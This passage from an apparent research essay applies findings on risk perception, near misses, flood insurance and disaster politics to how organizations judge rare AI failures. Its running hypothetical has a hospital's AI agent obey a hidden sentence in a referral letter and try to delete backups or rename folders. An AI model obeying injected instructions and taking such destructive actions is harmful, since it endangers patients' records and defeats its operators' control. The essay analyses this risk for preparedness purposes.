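Suppose someone must choose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, so the sure loss is like an insurance premium slightly below the expected damage. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students at the Technion, a university in Haifa, three problems each from a set of six that included this one. Half the students read the odds on a screen. The other half saw two buttons and could press each as often as they liked, seeing one sample outcome per press, before making a single choice for real money at 2 cents a point.

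Of the 25 students who read the odds of this problem, 64% took the sure loss, compared with 28% of the 25 who pressed buttons. Psychologists call choices based on stated odds "decisions from description" and choices based on outcomes the person has seen "decisions from experience". People who read the odds tend to give a rare event more weight than its probability warrants, as predicted by prospect theory, an influential psychological account of risky choice. The students who pressed buttons gave rare events too little weight. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

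Much of the difference came from what the students happened to see. They drew a median of 15 outcomes per problem, split about evenly between the buttons, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its probability. In the insurance-like problem, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than expected chose the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected.

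By the earlier formula for a clean record, someone who draws seven times has a 93% chance of missing an event that has a 1% probability on each draw. The chance is 82% with 20 draws and still 37% with 100. If 100 hospitals each processed 100 letters with an agent that failed 1% of the time, about 37 would see no failure, 37 would see one and 26 would see two or more. Their records would show the correct 1% failure rate on average, but the hospitals that saw no failure would have nothing on record to justify spending money on a defense.

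*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The average gap between experience and description was 9.7 percentage points, much smaller than in the Technion experiment. It was about 20 points when one option was safe and close to zero when both were risky. Few AI defenses remove a danger completely, so an organization deciding whether to pay for one faces something closer to a choice between two risks. The larger gap applies when an organization can pay a fixed price to remove a danger, because it is then choosing between a safe option and a risky one.

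In 36% of the trials that Wulff and colleagues examined, participants who were free to stop sampling never saw at least one of the possible outcomes. In those trials, they still chose sensibly given what they had seen, typically picking the option with the better average in their own draws 89% of the time. They needed more information, since better reasoning about what they had seen would not have helped much.

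Missing information does not explain the whole gap. When Wulff and colleagues looked only at cases in which a participant's draws closely matched the true odds, a gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) also argue that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error can explain. One possible cause is recency, the tendency to give recent outcomes more weight. In the Technion experiment, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices and the first half predicted 59%. Later results were mixed. Of 21 studies that Wulff and colleagues counted, 10 found recency, nine found none, and two found that early draws mattered more.

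*Dynamics in risk taking with a low-probability hazard* (Royal, 2017) found no recency effect in an insurance experiment, but participants bought insurance less often when they faced the same risk over many periods. They also gave more weight to outcomes that changed their own earnings than to outcomes they only watched. If developers behave the same way, they will learn less from a competitor's accident than from one of their own.

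Hertwig and colleagues use the distinction between experience and description to explain why doctors and parents may disagree about vaccination. A parent can read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis, while the doctor remembers many children who had no trouble. A hospital's tester and its records clerks could disagree about an AI agent for a similar reason. The tester has a report that describes the failure, while the clerks have watched the agent handle thousands of letters correctly. The clerks' experience is real evidence, but if no letter with a hidden sentence has ever arrived, it is little help in predicting how the agent would handle one.

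### Probability neglect

This evidence suggests that managers who read about a rare failure would, if anything, be too cautious. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) described an extreme form of this caution in *Probability Neglect*. He argued that when a danger arouses strong emotions, people focus on how bad the outcome would be and think too little about how likely it is. Large differences in probability still affect them, but much less than standard theory predicts.

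His clearest evidence came from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a $20 penalty and say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The median answer was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. Other people imagined a short, painful but harmless electric shock instead, and their median answer rose only from $7 to $10. People would pay seven times as much to avoid the shock as to avoid the penalty at a 1% chance, but only about half as much at 99%.

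Rottenstreich and Hsee also asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favorite movie star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss. When they had a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), a large project to repeat well-known psychology experiments, asked 7,218 people the question and did not reproduce this result. In that study, 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction. FORRT lists no other attempt to repeat the original experiment.

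The project did not repeat the shock question, so it did not overturn that result, but *A shocking experiment* casts some doubt on it. Its participants chose between gambles over real electric shocks, and they weighted probabilities about as people do with money. Psychologists have also reported that people choose differently about medical treatments than about money, so emotion may well matter in some settings. Still, the laboratory evidence that fear makes people neglect probability is weaker than its reputation suggests.

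Even if probability neglect is strong, it mostly predicts overreaction. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, which Sunstein wrote with the economist Richard Zeckhauser, concludes that people who neglect probability will often take excessive preventive action, as will corporations and governments. That might explain a rush of expensive AI rules after a frightening accident, but not why a hospital would ignore a hidden sentence in a referral letter, which frightens hardly anyone. Films and novels have made some AI dangers vivid before they happen, and probability neglect could make people worry too much about those while a dull failure in a backup system gets no attention.

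Sunstein also suggests that people may do well to focus on the worst case when nobody can assign a probability, an exception that matters for unprecedented failures. Critics who accuse a cautious regulator of neglecting probability should therefore be able to give a rough estimate of it.

### The threshold of concern

People often treat a small enough probability as zero. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) describes laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. Standard theory predicts the reverse, because insurance is most valuable to people against losses they could not absorb. The article suggests that people may feel each additional dollar of loss less than the one before, or that they may refuse to protect themselves against losses whose probability falls below a threshold of concern.

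In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had participants bid real money for insurance over many rounds. In one experiment, the possible loss was $4 and its probability ranged from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected 4 cents. The researchers then raised the loss to $40, so the expected loss at 1% was 40 cents. Bids split the same way, and the split lasted through 50 rounds. People learn little about a 1% risk from 50 rounds, because there is about a 60% chance that no loss will occur in any of them.

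An average can hide such a split. If half the participants bid nothing and half bid 80 cents, the average bid of 40 cents would equal the expected loss even though nobody had bid sensibly. Similarly, an industry's total spending on an AI danger could look about right even if a few companies spent far too much and the rest spent nothing.

*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* found that many people paid nothing for protection even with large sums at stake, while many others paid surprisingly large amounts. When the odds were ambiguous rather than exact, fewer people refused to pay, and those who paid offered more. The odds of an unprecedented AI failure are always ambiguous, so people might neglect it somewhat less than a well-measured risk of the same size.

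Ignoring small risks can be reasonable. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, explain the threshold below which people ignore a risk by the cost of finding out how likely a rare event is. For example, a hospital manager who guesses that a flaw will cost $10,000 on average would sensibly skip a proper assessment costing $20,000, and so never learn that the true expected loss is $500,000. On this account, people's reasoning is sound, and an insurer or regulator could remove the obstacle by paying for the assessment once and giving everyone the result.

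A threshold for ignoring risk that suits an individual may be wrong for a whole population. Sunstein observes that one person can sensibly ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, but that a regulator should pay attention if 200 million people face it, because about 400 of them would be victims. He also reports a study in which researchers told people that their chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 (1 in 4 million) per trip. Ninety percent said they would not wear a seat belt, though the risk adds up to about 1% over 40,000 trips. If an AI agent that processed hospital letters deleted a hospital's backups at the same rate, once in every 4 million letters, a country whose hospitals process a million letters a year would have such a deletion about once every four years.

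Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, tested whether people could judge low probabilities. They told participants how likely a serious accident was at a chemical plant and asked about the plant's safety. According to Sunstein, the average amount people would pay for insurance was about the same whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. Each participant saw only one of these figures, and few people know whether a risk of 1 in a million is high for a chemical plant. The experimenters also offered comparisons with other dangers, such as fatal car accidents, and concluded that people need fairly rich context like this before they can use a low probability.

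Even when people see two risk reductions side by side, they can respond too little to the difference in size. Sunstein cites work by Michael Jones-Lee and colleagues in which people would pay only 20% more to cut their risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000. In proportion to the benefit, they should have paid three times as much. People also care more about reducing a risk from 1% to zero than from 4% to 3%. This puts most AI defenses at a disadvantage, because their makers can rarely promise to eliminate a danger.

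### Before and after an incident

Together, the threshold of concern and probability neglect predict that people will do too little before an incident and too much after it. Suppose the hospital's managers treat any yearly probability below 1 in 1,000 as zero. They estimate a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of losing the backups, which would cost $10 million. The expected loss is $5,000 a year, but they spend nothing.

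Suppose another hospital then loses its backups. A careful analyst might raise the estimated probability to 1 in 500, which makes a perfect defense worth $20,000 a year. The risk is now above the managers' threshold, and they are picturing an emergency ward without patient records, so they might approve $500,000. They would have gone from spending $5,000 too little to spending $480,000 too much, although the estimated probability had only quadrupled.

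Underspending is the smaller error in this example because the loss is fairly small. The threshold depends only on probability, so ignoring risks below it does the most damage when the possible loss is greatest. A developer that ignored a 1-in-2,000 annual chance of causing $10 billion in damage would be ignoring an expected loss of $5 million a year.

An incident pushes the perceived probability over the threshold partly through the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily one can recall examples. Seeing a house on fire probably raises a person's estimate of the danger more than reading about a fire in the newspaper. People have no examples of an unprecedented failure to recall. After the first incident, everyone can recall the same one, which may be far worse or stranger than a typical case. Trout expects availability bias, among other distortions,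 in companies building the most advanced AI.

In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein suggests using the same habit as a remedy, because people are much more likely to protect themselves when reminded of cases in which things went wrong. For an AI failure that has never happened, the reminder would have to be a precursor, a demonstration or an accident from another industry. A vivid demonstration could cause the same overreaction as a real incident, so whoever presents it should also give the best available estimate of how likely the failure is.

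This before-and-after prediction combines results from separate experiments. It is most reliable for the initial neglect, since several laboratories have found people who pay nothing to avoid a small risk. The later jump depends more on disputed evidence about emotion. Flood insurance records offer a better test of that jump, because households can buy or drop coverage after a real flood.

### Near misses

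An organization may also get a warning without suffering a loss. In the hospital's near miss, the agent tried to delete backups after receiving a letter, and a technician happened to stop it. Suppose the managers had previously thought there was a 10% chance that the agent was dangerous, meaning that it would attempt a deletion on one letter in 100, and a 90% chance that it would do so on only one letter in 10,000. An attempted deletion is 100 times as likely from a dangerous agent, so the managers should now be about 92% sure that theirs is dangerous. If they record only that a letter arrived and no backups were lost, their estimate will stay at about 10%.

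Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people respond to lucky escapes in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants controlled an imaginary Mars rover and decided whether to drive through a dust storm that might wreck it or wait for the storm to pass. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive than those who did not, although both groups knew the odds of damage. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the lucky escapes had made the same odds feel less dangerous.

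People do not always respond to near misses this way. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin used scenarios about hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern held for people with different amounts of real experience with the hazards.

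How someone writes up an event could therefore affect whether an organization prepares. A hospital could report that the backups were intact and that staff restored the connection within an hour, or that the agent tried to delete every backup and a technician who knew nothing about it unplugged the right cable. Both accounts could be true. In the scenarios, the experimenters decided how much of the danger to reveal, but in a company someone must first notice the danger, as with the alerts that preceded the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

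### From individuals to boards and agencies

Olschewski et al. (2023) point out in *The Future of Decisions From Experience* that most experiments on learning from experience use a simplified task in which people repeatedly sample numbers from two options. The options stay the same while participants learn, whereas an AI developer may replace its model several times a year. The small payments in these experiments are a less serious problem, because Wulff and colleagues found no sign that paying participants according to their choices altered the description-experience gap, and people also refused to insure when the stakes were large.

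There is less evidence about professionals. Sunstein cites a study in which people making hypothetical managerial decisions rarely asked for data on probabilities. *High Stakes Decision Making* (2012) connects the insurance experiments to the chemical industry before 1984, when a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Firms had judged such an accident so unlikely that they did not consider it. The probability may have fallen below their threshold of concern, but they may also have expected other people to bear most of the loss.

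Johnson argues that government scientists are prone to misjudge the dangers of their own experiments, and that officials find it hard to take seriously a disaster that sounds like science fiction. He bases his argument partly on the same psychology research, so it applies the laboratory findings to agencies but does not separately confirm them.

Organizations can also share records, unlike a student working alone at a computer. A person who draws 20 outcomes has an 82% chance of missing a 1% event. If 100 hospitals each processed 20 letters and shared their records, the chance that all of them would miss an event that occurs in 1% of letters is about two in a billion. Sharing would help much less with an event that occurs once in 10,000 letters, because the 100 hospitals together would still have an 82% chance of missing it.

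How a group decides can matter as much as its members' psychology. Suppose each of nine board members independently has a 60% chance of treating a risk as zero. If the board decides by majority vote, it has a 73% chance of doing nothing. If any one member can insist on a safeguard, that chance falls to 1%, but the board will also pay for many safeguards against dangers that never appear. Real board members talk before they vote, and experiments on people deciding alone cannot show whether the worried members persuade the others or keep quiet.

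## Field data: how households, companies and voters respond to disasters

Insurance records, company accounts and election returns show how people respond to rare dangers when the losses are real and they face the same decision every year or every few years. The records cover the time before and after a disaster, so researchers can check whether people do too little beforehand and too much later. They show that people clearly take more precautions after a disaster, then return to their old habits fairly quickly. It is less clear whether the increase in precautions is excessive, or even voluntary.

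### Households and flood insurance

American home insurance excludes flood damage, so households must decide each year whether to buy separate cover from a federal program. Because the program sets its prices by flood zone and barely changes them after a flood, a rise in sales afterwards probably reflects a change in how people see the danger. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked the number of policies per person in communities across the country from 1990 to 2007. The president declared a disaster for 643 floods in that period, and 92% of the counties in the data had at least one of them. Gallagher compared each flooded community with itself in the year before the flood, allowing for anything that affected its whole state in a given year.

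The number of flood insurance policies in a town was flat in the years before a flood. It rose by 8% in the year of the flood and peaked the year after at 9% above its pre-flood level. It then declined, and after nine years the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When a town flooded again, the number rose and fell in the same way. Less costly floods produced as large a jump as costly ones, which suggests that people were revising their estimate of how often floods happen rather than how much damage they do.

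One more flood should not have changed households' estimates of the yearly flood probability much, because most communities had decades of records. In the standard model that Gallagher tested, a household that knows of *S* floods in *t* years estimates the yearly probability as (*S* + α)/(*t* + α + β), where α and β describe what it believed before it saw any records. Ignoring that initial belief, five floods in 50 years give an estimate of 10%. A sixth flood in the 51st year raises it to 11.8%, and nine dry years bring it back to 10%.

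If the household instead gives each year only 80% as much weight as the year after it, its 50 years of records count for about five. Starting from the same 10%, its estimate rises to 28% after a flood, then falls to about 9% after five dry years. The 80% is only an illustration, but real insurance sales fit this pattern better than equal weighting of every year. The best-fitting versions of Gallagher's model all gave older floods less weight. The American Economic Association's *Will there be a spike in flood insurance take-up in 2016?* (2016) describes his results from a longer set of county records, in which sales returned to normal after about 15 years. That would have taken about 15 years longer if households had remembered everything.

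Turnover alone could produce the same pattern even if nobody in the town forgot anything, because each year some residents leave and others arrive who know only about recent floods. Insurance did fall faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones, but counties with many newcomers did not respond to floods significantly differently from the rest. The availability heuristic also fits the data. An AI company whose managers change every few years could lose the memory of an incident even if everyone who was there remembers it vividly.

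People also responded to floods that they only saw on television. In communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, insurance rose by about a third as much as in the flooded places. Within a market, the response didn't depend on distance from the flood, or on whether the flooded county had a flood history similar to the household's own, which would have made the news more relevant. If organizations respond to AI incidents in the same way, a hospital may react strongly to a famous failure of a system unlike its own and miss a little-known failure of the model it uses.

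Much of the jump in flood insurance in flooded places may have been compulsory, because households that accept federal disaster aid have to keep flood insurance afterward. Kousky (2017), in *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?*, studied the Atlantic and Gulf coasts from 2001 to 2010 and found that purchases rose by 7.2% in the year after a hurricane. Excluding the policies that the aid rules required, the rise was only 1.5%. The whole increase disappeared within three years.

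The aid rules cannot easily explain why people bought insurance in unflooded areas that shared a television market with flooded areas, since they had no flood damage to claim for. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke (2023) also found, in *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption among US Households*, that insurance rose 7% the year after a flood disaster in places where it is voluntary. The increase was gone after five years, and sooner in inland states. The 7% rise is hard to reconcile with Kousky's 1.5%, unless many of the new buyers lived where insurance is normally optional but had taken aid that required them to buy it.

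These responses look modest compared with the heavy overspending that some laboratory results predict. A 9% rise is small when more than two-thirds of flood-exposed properties have no flood insurance, according to estimates cited by Choi and colleagues. Gallagher thinks households probably insure too little in ordinary times and suggests multi-year or automatically renewing contracts, which would keep their coverage at the level they choose just after a flood. He is cautious about this because most households pay 30% to 40% more than their expected damage, and because people who respond to irrelevant floods on television may be buying coverage they don't need.

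### Companies that a hurricane missed

Dessaint and Matray (2017), in *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, tested whether having advisers, committees and shareholders makes company managers better judges of a rare danger. They studied companies with headquarters just outside the areas hit by 15 hurricanes, each of which caused more than $5 billion of damage in the United States between 1989 and 2008. Companies hold cash partly to protect against a sudden shortage, such as the one that follows a storm. A hurricane does not make another one more likely in the next few years, so the companies it missed had no new reason to save.

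Companies near the storm saved anyway, increasing their cash within three quarters by about 1.1% of total assets, or roughly $15 million each, compared with companies farther away. They were also more likely to mention hurricane risk in their filings to regulators. Both effects had disappeared two years after the storm.

Dessaint and Matray consider the $15 million cash reserve far too large. A hurricane takes about $14 million off the market value of a company it hits, and a neighboring company has about a 6% chance of being hit, so its expected loss is only about $800,000. Comparing the reserve with this loss is somewhat unfair, because the reserve is not an insurance premium and the company still owns the money. It gives up only what the money would have earned elsewhere, which is $300,000 a year if the return is 2%.

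The timing is better evidence of a mistake. The risk was the same throughout, so if $15 million was the right amount to add, managers should have added it before the storm and kept it afterward. If they had just learned how common hurricanes were, they should have let the reserve fall slowly over many quiet years, but it was gone in two. In ordinary times, companies exposed to hurricanes held no more cash than others unless their chance of a disaster exceeded roughly 10% to 15%. This looks like a threshold of concern, although the cost of adjusting a reserve might also explain it.

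A storm could also have disrupted business in neighboring counties and given managers a practical reason to save. Dessaint and Matray checked this by looking at American companies in earthquake zones. These companies built up cash after violent earthquakes in other countries, even though those earthquakes probably didn't disrupt their business.

Companies added cash after their first and second near misses, but from the third onward, near misses had almost no effect on their cash holdings. Dessaint and Matray take this as a sign that managers overreact less once an event becomes familiar. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether experienced companies neglect the danger in ordinary times. By the third storm, managers might have settled on a sensible reserve, or they might have concluded that hurricanes always miss, as players of the Mars rover game seemed to conclude about dust storms.

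Professional investors behave similarly. *Do Fund Managers Misestimate Climatic Disaster Risk* (Alok, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reports that fund managers inside a disaster region avoided the stocks of local companies much more than distant managers did, and that the difference faded with time. *Do salient climatic risks affect shareholder voting?* (Fich and Xu, 2025) examined 357,649 investor votes on environmental proposals. Just after a hurricane struck a mutual fund's home area, the fund was more likely to support such proposals at companies the storm had not touched. An AI incident might likewise make shareholders more willing to demand safeguards from developers that had no part in it, at least for a few months.

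### Organizations after their own failures

A company that causes a disaster learns more about its own weaknesses than one that only watches, and it has more reason to change. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) argue that such companies alternate between focusing on safety and pursuing other goals, such as innovation. A serious error shifts their focus to safety. As the effect of the error weakens, they return to the other goals, which makes another error more likely.

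The researchers built the theory from the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, then tested it on drug makers. UT News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of 146 companies had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004, such as a withdrawal from the market or a new boxed warning on the label. Afterward, those companies applied for significantly fewer patents, did more drug testing and published more articles on new clinical trials. Their caution then declined. Polidoro said that no data point in the sample showed a company giving equal attention to safety and to its other goals.

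Regulators may have required some of the additional trials, much as the aid rules required households to buy flood insurance. The shift toward safety may therefore overstate how much managers changed their minds. The decline is still a warning for AI developers, which also have to divide researchers and computing power between safety and new products. UT News lists staff turnover, reorganization, investor pressure and long periods without serious errors among the causes of forgetting, and a fast-growing AI company could easily have all of them at once.

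Evidence from rocket launches is more hopeful. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai reported in 2010 that organizations launching satellites and shuttles learned more from failures than from successes, and that the knowledge gained from failure faded more slowly. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* summarizes their result as showing that the more failed launches an organization had behind it, the more likely its next launch was to succeed. But *The Empirics* also notes that researchers who do fieldwork inside organizations see so little learning from failure that almost any evidence of it is surprising.

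The finding may not carry over to other industries. In *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development*, Garzón-Vico, Rosier and colleagues (2019) found that past successes helped drug developers more than late-stage failures did, and that experience of other companies' related failures was associated with a higher chance of failure. Rocket launch failures are "high profile and hard to conceal", according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). When a rocket explodes, the failure is obvious and engineers can start looking for the cause. But if hidden instructions lead an AI agent to delete a hospital's backups, the staff may blame an ordinary software fault and learn nothing about the instructions.

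In *Study shows failure better teacher than success* (2010), Desai recommends that organizations study small failures and near misses. The history of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan told in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, shows how hard that can be when small failures keep ending without disaster. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to damage them. In 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found such damage. They analyzed it and decided that the seals still had a margin of safety, and the flights continued.

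The seals were damaged again on later flights, and each safe return made the damage look more normal. On a very cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed and *Challenger* broke apart, killing its crew of seven. Vaughan called this growing acceptance of damage the normalization of deviance. In her account, the managers followed the official procedure for accepting a risk and gradually accepted more damage. They were not knowingly breaking rules to meet a schedule.

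Something similar could happen at the hospital. If its agent followed a hidden instruction and renamed a folder, the technicians might investigate the first time, decide that no records were at risk and list the behavior as a known quirk. After 20 harmless cases, they might stop reporting it. Those cases would show that the agent regularly follows strangers' instructions, but the staff would have come to treat them as proof that this does no harm. One well-documented disaster shows that a long series of precursors can make people less worried, but it cannot show how often this happens in organizations.

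### What voters reward

Governments have a further reason to wait if voters reward relief more than preparedness. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with how those counties voted in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They then estimated how much the vote for the president's party changed when spending in a county changed, controlling for the county's lasting characteristics, its previous vote, the national swing and the damage it had suffered.

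Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote in a county, or one additional vote for about every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. The researchers concluded that "Voters seem interested only in the cure". Federal spending under presidents of both parties followed the same pattern, averaging $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

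To find out what this imbalance cost, Healy and Malhotra estimated how much damage preparedness prevents. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles was associated with about 0.105% less disaster damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the reduction was worth about $49.4 million. Preparedness spending was $670 million, so a 1% increase was $6.7 million. That works out to $7.37 of damage prevented in a single cycle for each additional dollar spent.

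The projects keep preventing damage in later cycles, but less each time. Healy and Malhotra assumed that the projects wear out at 6% a year and discounted future savings at 4% a year. At those rates, the savings in successive cycles are worth about $5.00, $3.39, $2.30 and so on, for a total of roughly $15.

The $15 estimate is imprecise, though writers on disaster policy often quote it as a fixed return. Its standard error implies a 95% range of about $3 to $27, which doesn't include uncertainty about the assumed rates. The $15 is also an average over past projects. The government probably funded the most urgent ones first, so the next dollar would prevent less damage. Even a return at the bottom of the range would make preparedness a good investment, but the figure can't be used to estimate the return on AI safeguards, for which nobody has comparable records of damage.

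Healy and Malhotra also looked for reasons why voters ignored preparedness spending. Voters ignored it even when a project started and finished within one presidential term, so confusion over which president deserved credit was probably not the main cause. Large projects won no more votes than small ones. Relief spending won votes only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for clearing debris or repairing public buildings. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data cannot show whether voters would reward preparedness spending paid out that way.

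A famous enough disaster can change what voters will pay for, even far from where it happened. In January 2005, California's water department described the state's flood risk as a "ticking time bomb". Large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. In New Orleans, concern faded quickly. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding, but by mid-2008 only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The second survey apparently asked for one priority instead of two, which would explain part of the drop but hardly all of it.

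### What voters say they want

Election results show what voters reward, which may differ from what they want. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. People who had lived through disasters chose about the same split as everyone else, whether the researchers measured exposure by self-report or by records of injuries and damage in their counties. People who were generally more patient gave slightly more to preparedness.

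Information increased support for preparedness, which experience had not done. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that more preparedness could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. That group gave preparedness about $5 million more than the $44 million average among people who did not get this information. Republicans and Democrats responded similarly. The effect is modest for such a dramatic claim, and the message also told people directly that preparedness was much cheaper than relief. Still, the result suggests that advocates of AI safeguards may gain more by showing that a defense works than by describing the danger again.

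Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, see the same 48% as good news because it is far above the share that the American government spends on preparedness. In their own survey of 2,932 adults in 2021, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Prevention kept its lead after people considered arguments for both sides, and most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government favored it. The support extends beyond surveys, since ballot measures to pay for disaster prevention have passed about as often as other ballot measures.

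Politicians may misjudge their voters. Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor found in 2022 that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than about preparedness. Gilens and colleagues report that people in that study who learned what their state was spending thought, on average, that it should spend about six times as much on both relief and preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief on the study, adds that legislators respond to what they think voters want but remain more willing to pay for relief than for preparedness.

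These surveys are compatible with the election results. People may want prevention and still fail to reward it, because relief is televised while a new flood wall attracts little notice. A survey that describes a governor's spending on prevention gives respondents information that most voters lack. If voters care about prevention but do not notice it, politicians would do better to publicize what they have built than to argue for prevention, as they would have to if voters did not care about it.

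One federal program from the 1990s hints that publicity helps governments get credit for preparedness. Project Impact gave 57 communities preparedness grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and residents in the planning. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 percentage points more favorable to them in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra warn that the counties may have differed in other ways. Testing AI systems for dangerous flaws gives voters even less to see than building flood walls, so a government might need to publish its test results to get credit.

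### Floods recur, and new AI failures have no record

Researchers can call a response to a flood or hurricane excessive because they know from long records roughly how often these disasters happen, so one more is weak evidence that the risk has changed. Gallagher assumed that each community's flood risk stayed constant for 50 years and found no sign that a flood in one year predicted a flood in the next. Dessaint and Matray used hurricane records going back to 1850, which show no trend in the number of hurricanes reaching the American mainland.

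A first AI failure could be much stronger evidence of future risk than another flood or hurricane. Suppose two analysts each put the yearly chance of some failure at 1%. One relies on the equivalent of 1,000 years of records (α = 10 and β = 990 in Gallagher's formula), and the other on the equivalent of only ten years (α = 0.1 and β = 9.9). If the failure happens once in the next year, the first analyst's estimate rises to 1.1%, while the second's rises to 10%. A tenfold increase in spending might be reasonable for the second analyst, even though it would be an overreaction for the first. The flood and hurricane studies therefore cannot show that organizations will overreact to a new kind of AI failure.

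How quickly people relax is easier to compare. After ten quiet years, the second analyst should still put the chance at about 5%, so an organization that returned to its old budget within two or three years would have relaxed too soon, unless it had fixed the flaw or retired the system that failed. AI developers replace their models often, so they may often claim this exception, and outsiders would have to check whether the new model lacks the old flaw.

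The field studies probably understate neglect in one respect, because the households were insuring their own homes and the companies were protecting their own cash, while a developer deciding whether to pay for a safeguard is often protecting strangers. The households could also buy a ready-made policy at a published price as soon as they became worried, but an organization that waits for the first AI failure may find that nobody has built the defense it needs.

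## The history of regulation after disasters

Governments that wait for a disaster may find that nobody has written the law they need, although in the best-known cases somebody had. American lawmakers had argued for years over drug safety and oil spills before they passed major laws in 1938 and 1990, and an international agency had published the guidelines behind two nuclear treaties of 1986. Other disasters, including some larger ones, led to no new law or only a weak one. Anyone who expects a first AI disaster to bring in rules that seem politically impossible today needs to know how often, and under what conditions, disasters have had that effect.

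### Focusing events and the three streams

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three streams of activity that mostly run separately. In the problem stream, officials choose which dangers and grievances to pay attention to. In the policy stream, specialists work out solutions and look for chances to use them. The politics stream covers who holds power, what interest groups want and what officials believe the public will accept. When all three come together, a window opens for a new law, usually briefly. Kingdon called a crisis that pushes a problem to officials' attention a focusing event.

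A focusing event directly draws attention to a problem, but a law also requires a workable bill and favorable politics. Suppose there is a 50% chance at any given time that someone has a workable bill to address a danger, and a 40% chance that the politics are favorable. If the two are independent, a disaster that makes everyone notice the danger has a 20% chance of producing a law. Having the bill ready beforehand raises that to 40%. In practice, a disaster can also change the politics, for instance by making an industry afraid to be seen opposing the bill.

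Thomas Birkland later narrowed Kingdon's loose term "focusing event" so that researchers could test it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that Birkland's focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, harms or threatens to harm an identifiable place or group, and comes to the attention of policymakers and the public at almost the same moment. He calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will get. Many disasters never lead officials to consider new action, and a single event usually has less effect than a series.

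Some AI failures would not meet this definition of a focusing event. If an agent deleted a hospital's backups and the hospital kept quiet, regulators might find out months later or never. Harm that builds up slowly across thousands of organizations would not qualify either. DeLeo and colleagues, who include Birkland, conclude that even COVID-19 was not a classic focusing event, because it spread over months, struck everywhere and did not surprise experts. They add that sudden events have more influence partly because officials can call them unforeseeable and avoid blame. Officials would find it harder to say that about an AI failure that researchers had already produced in tests.

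### The 1937 poisonings and the American drug law

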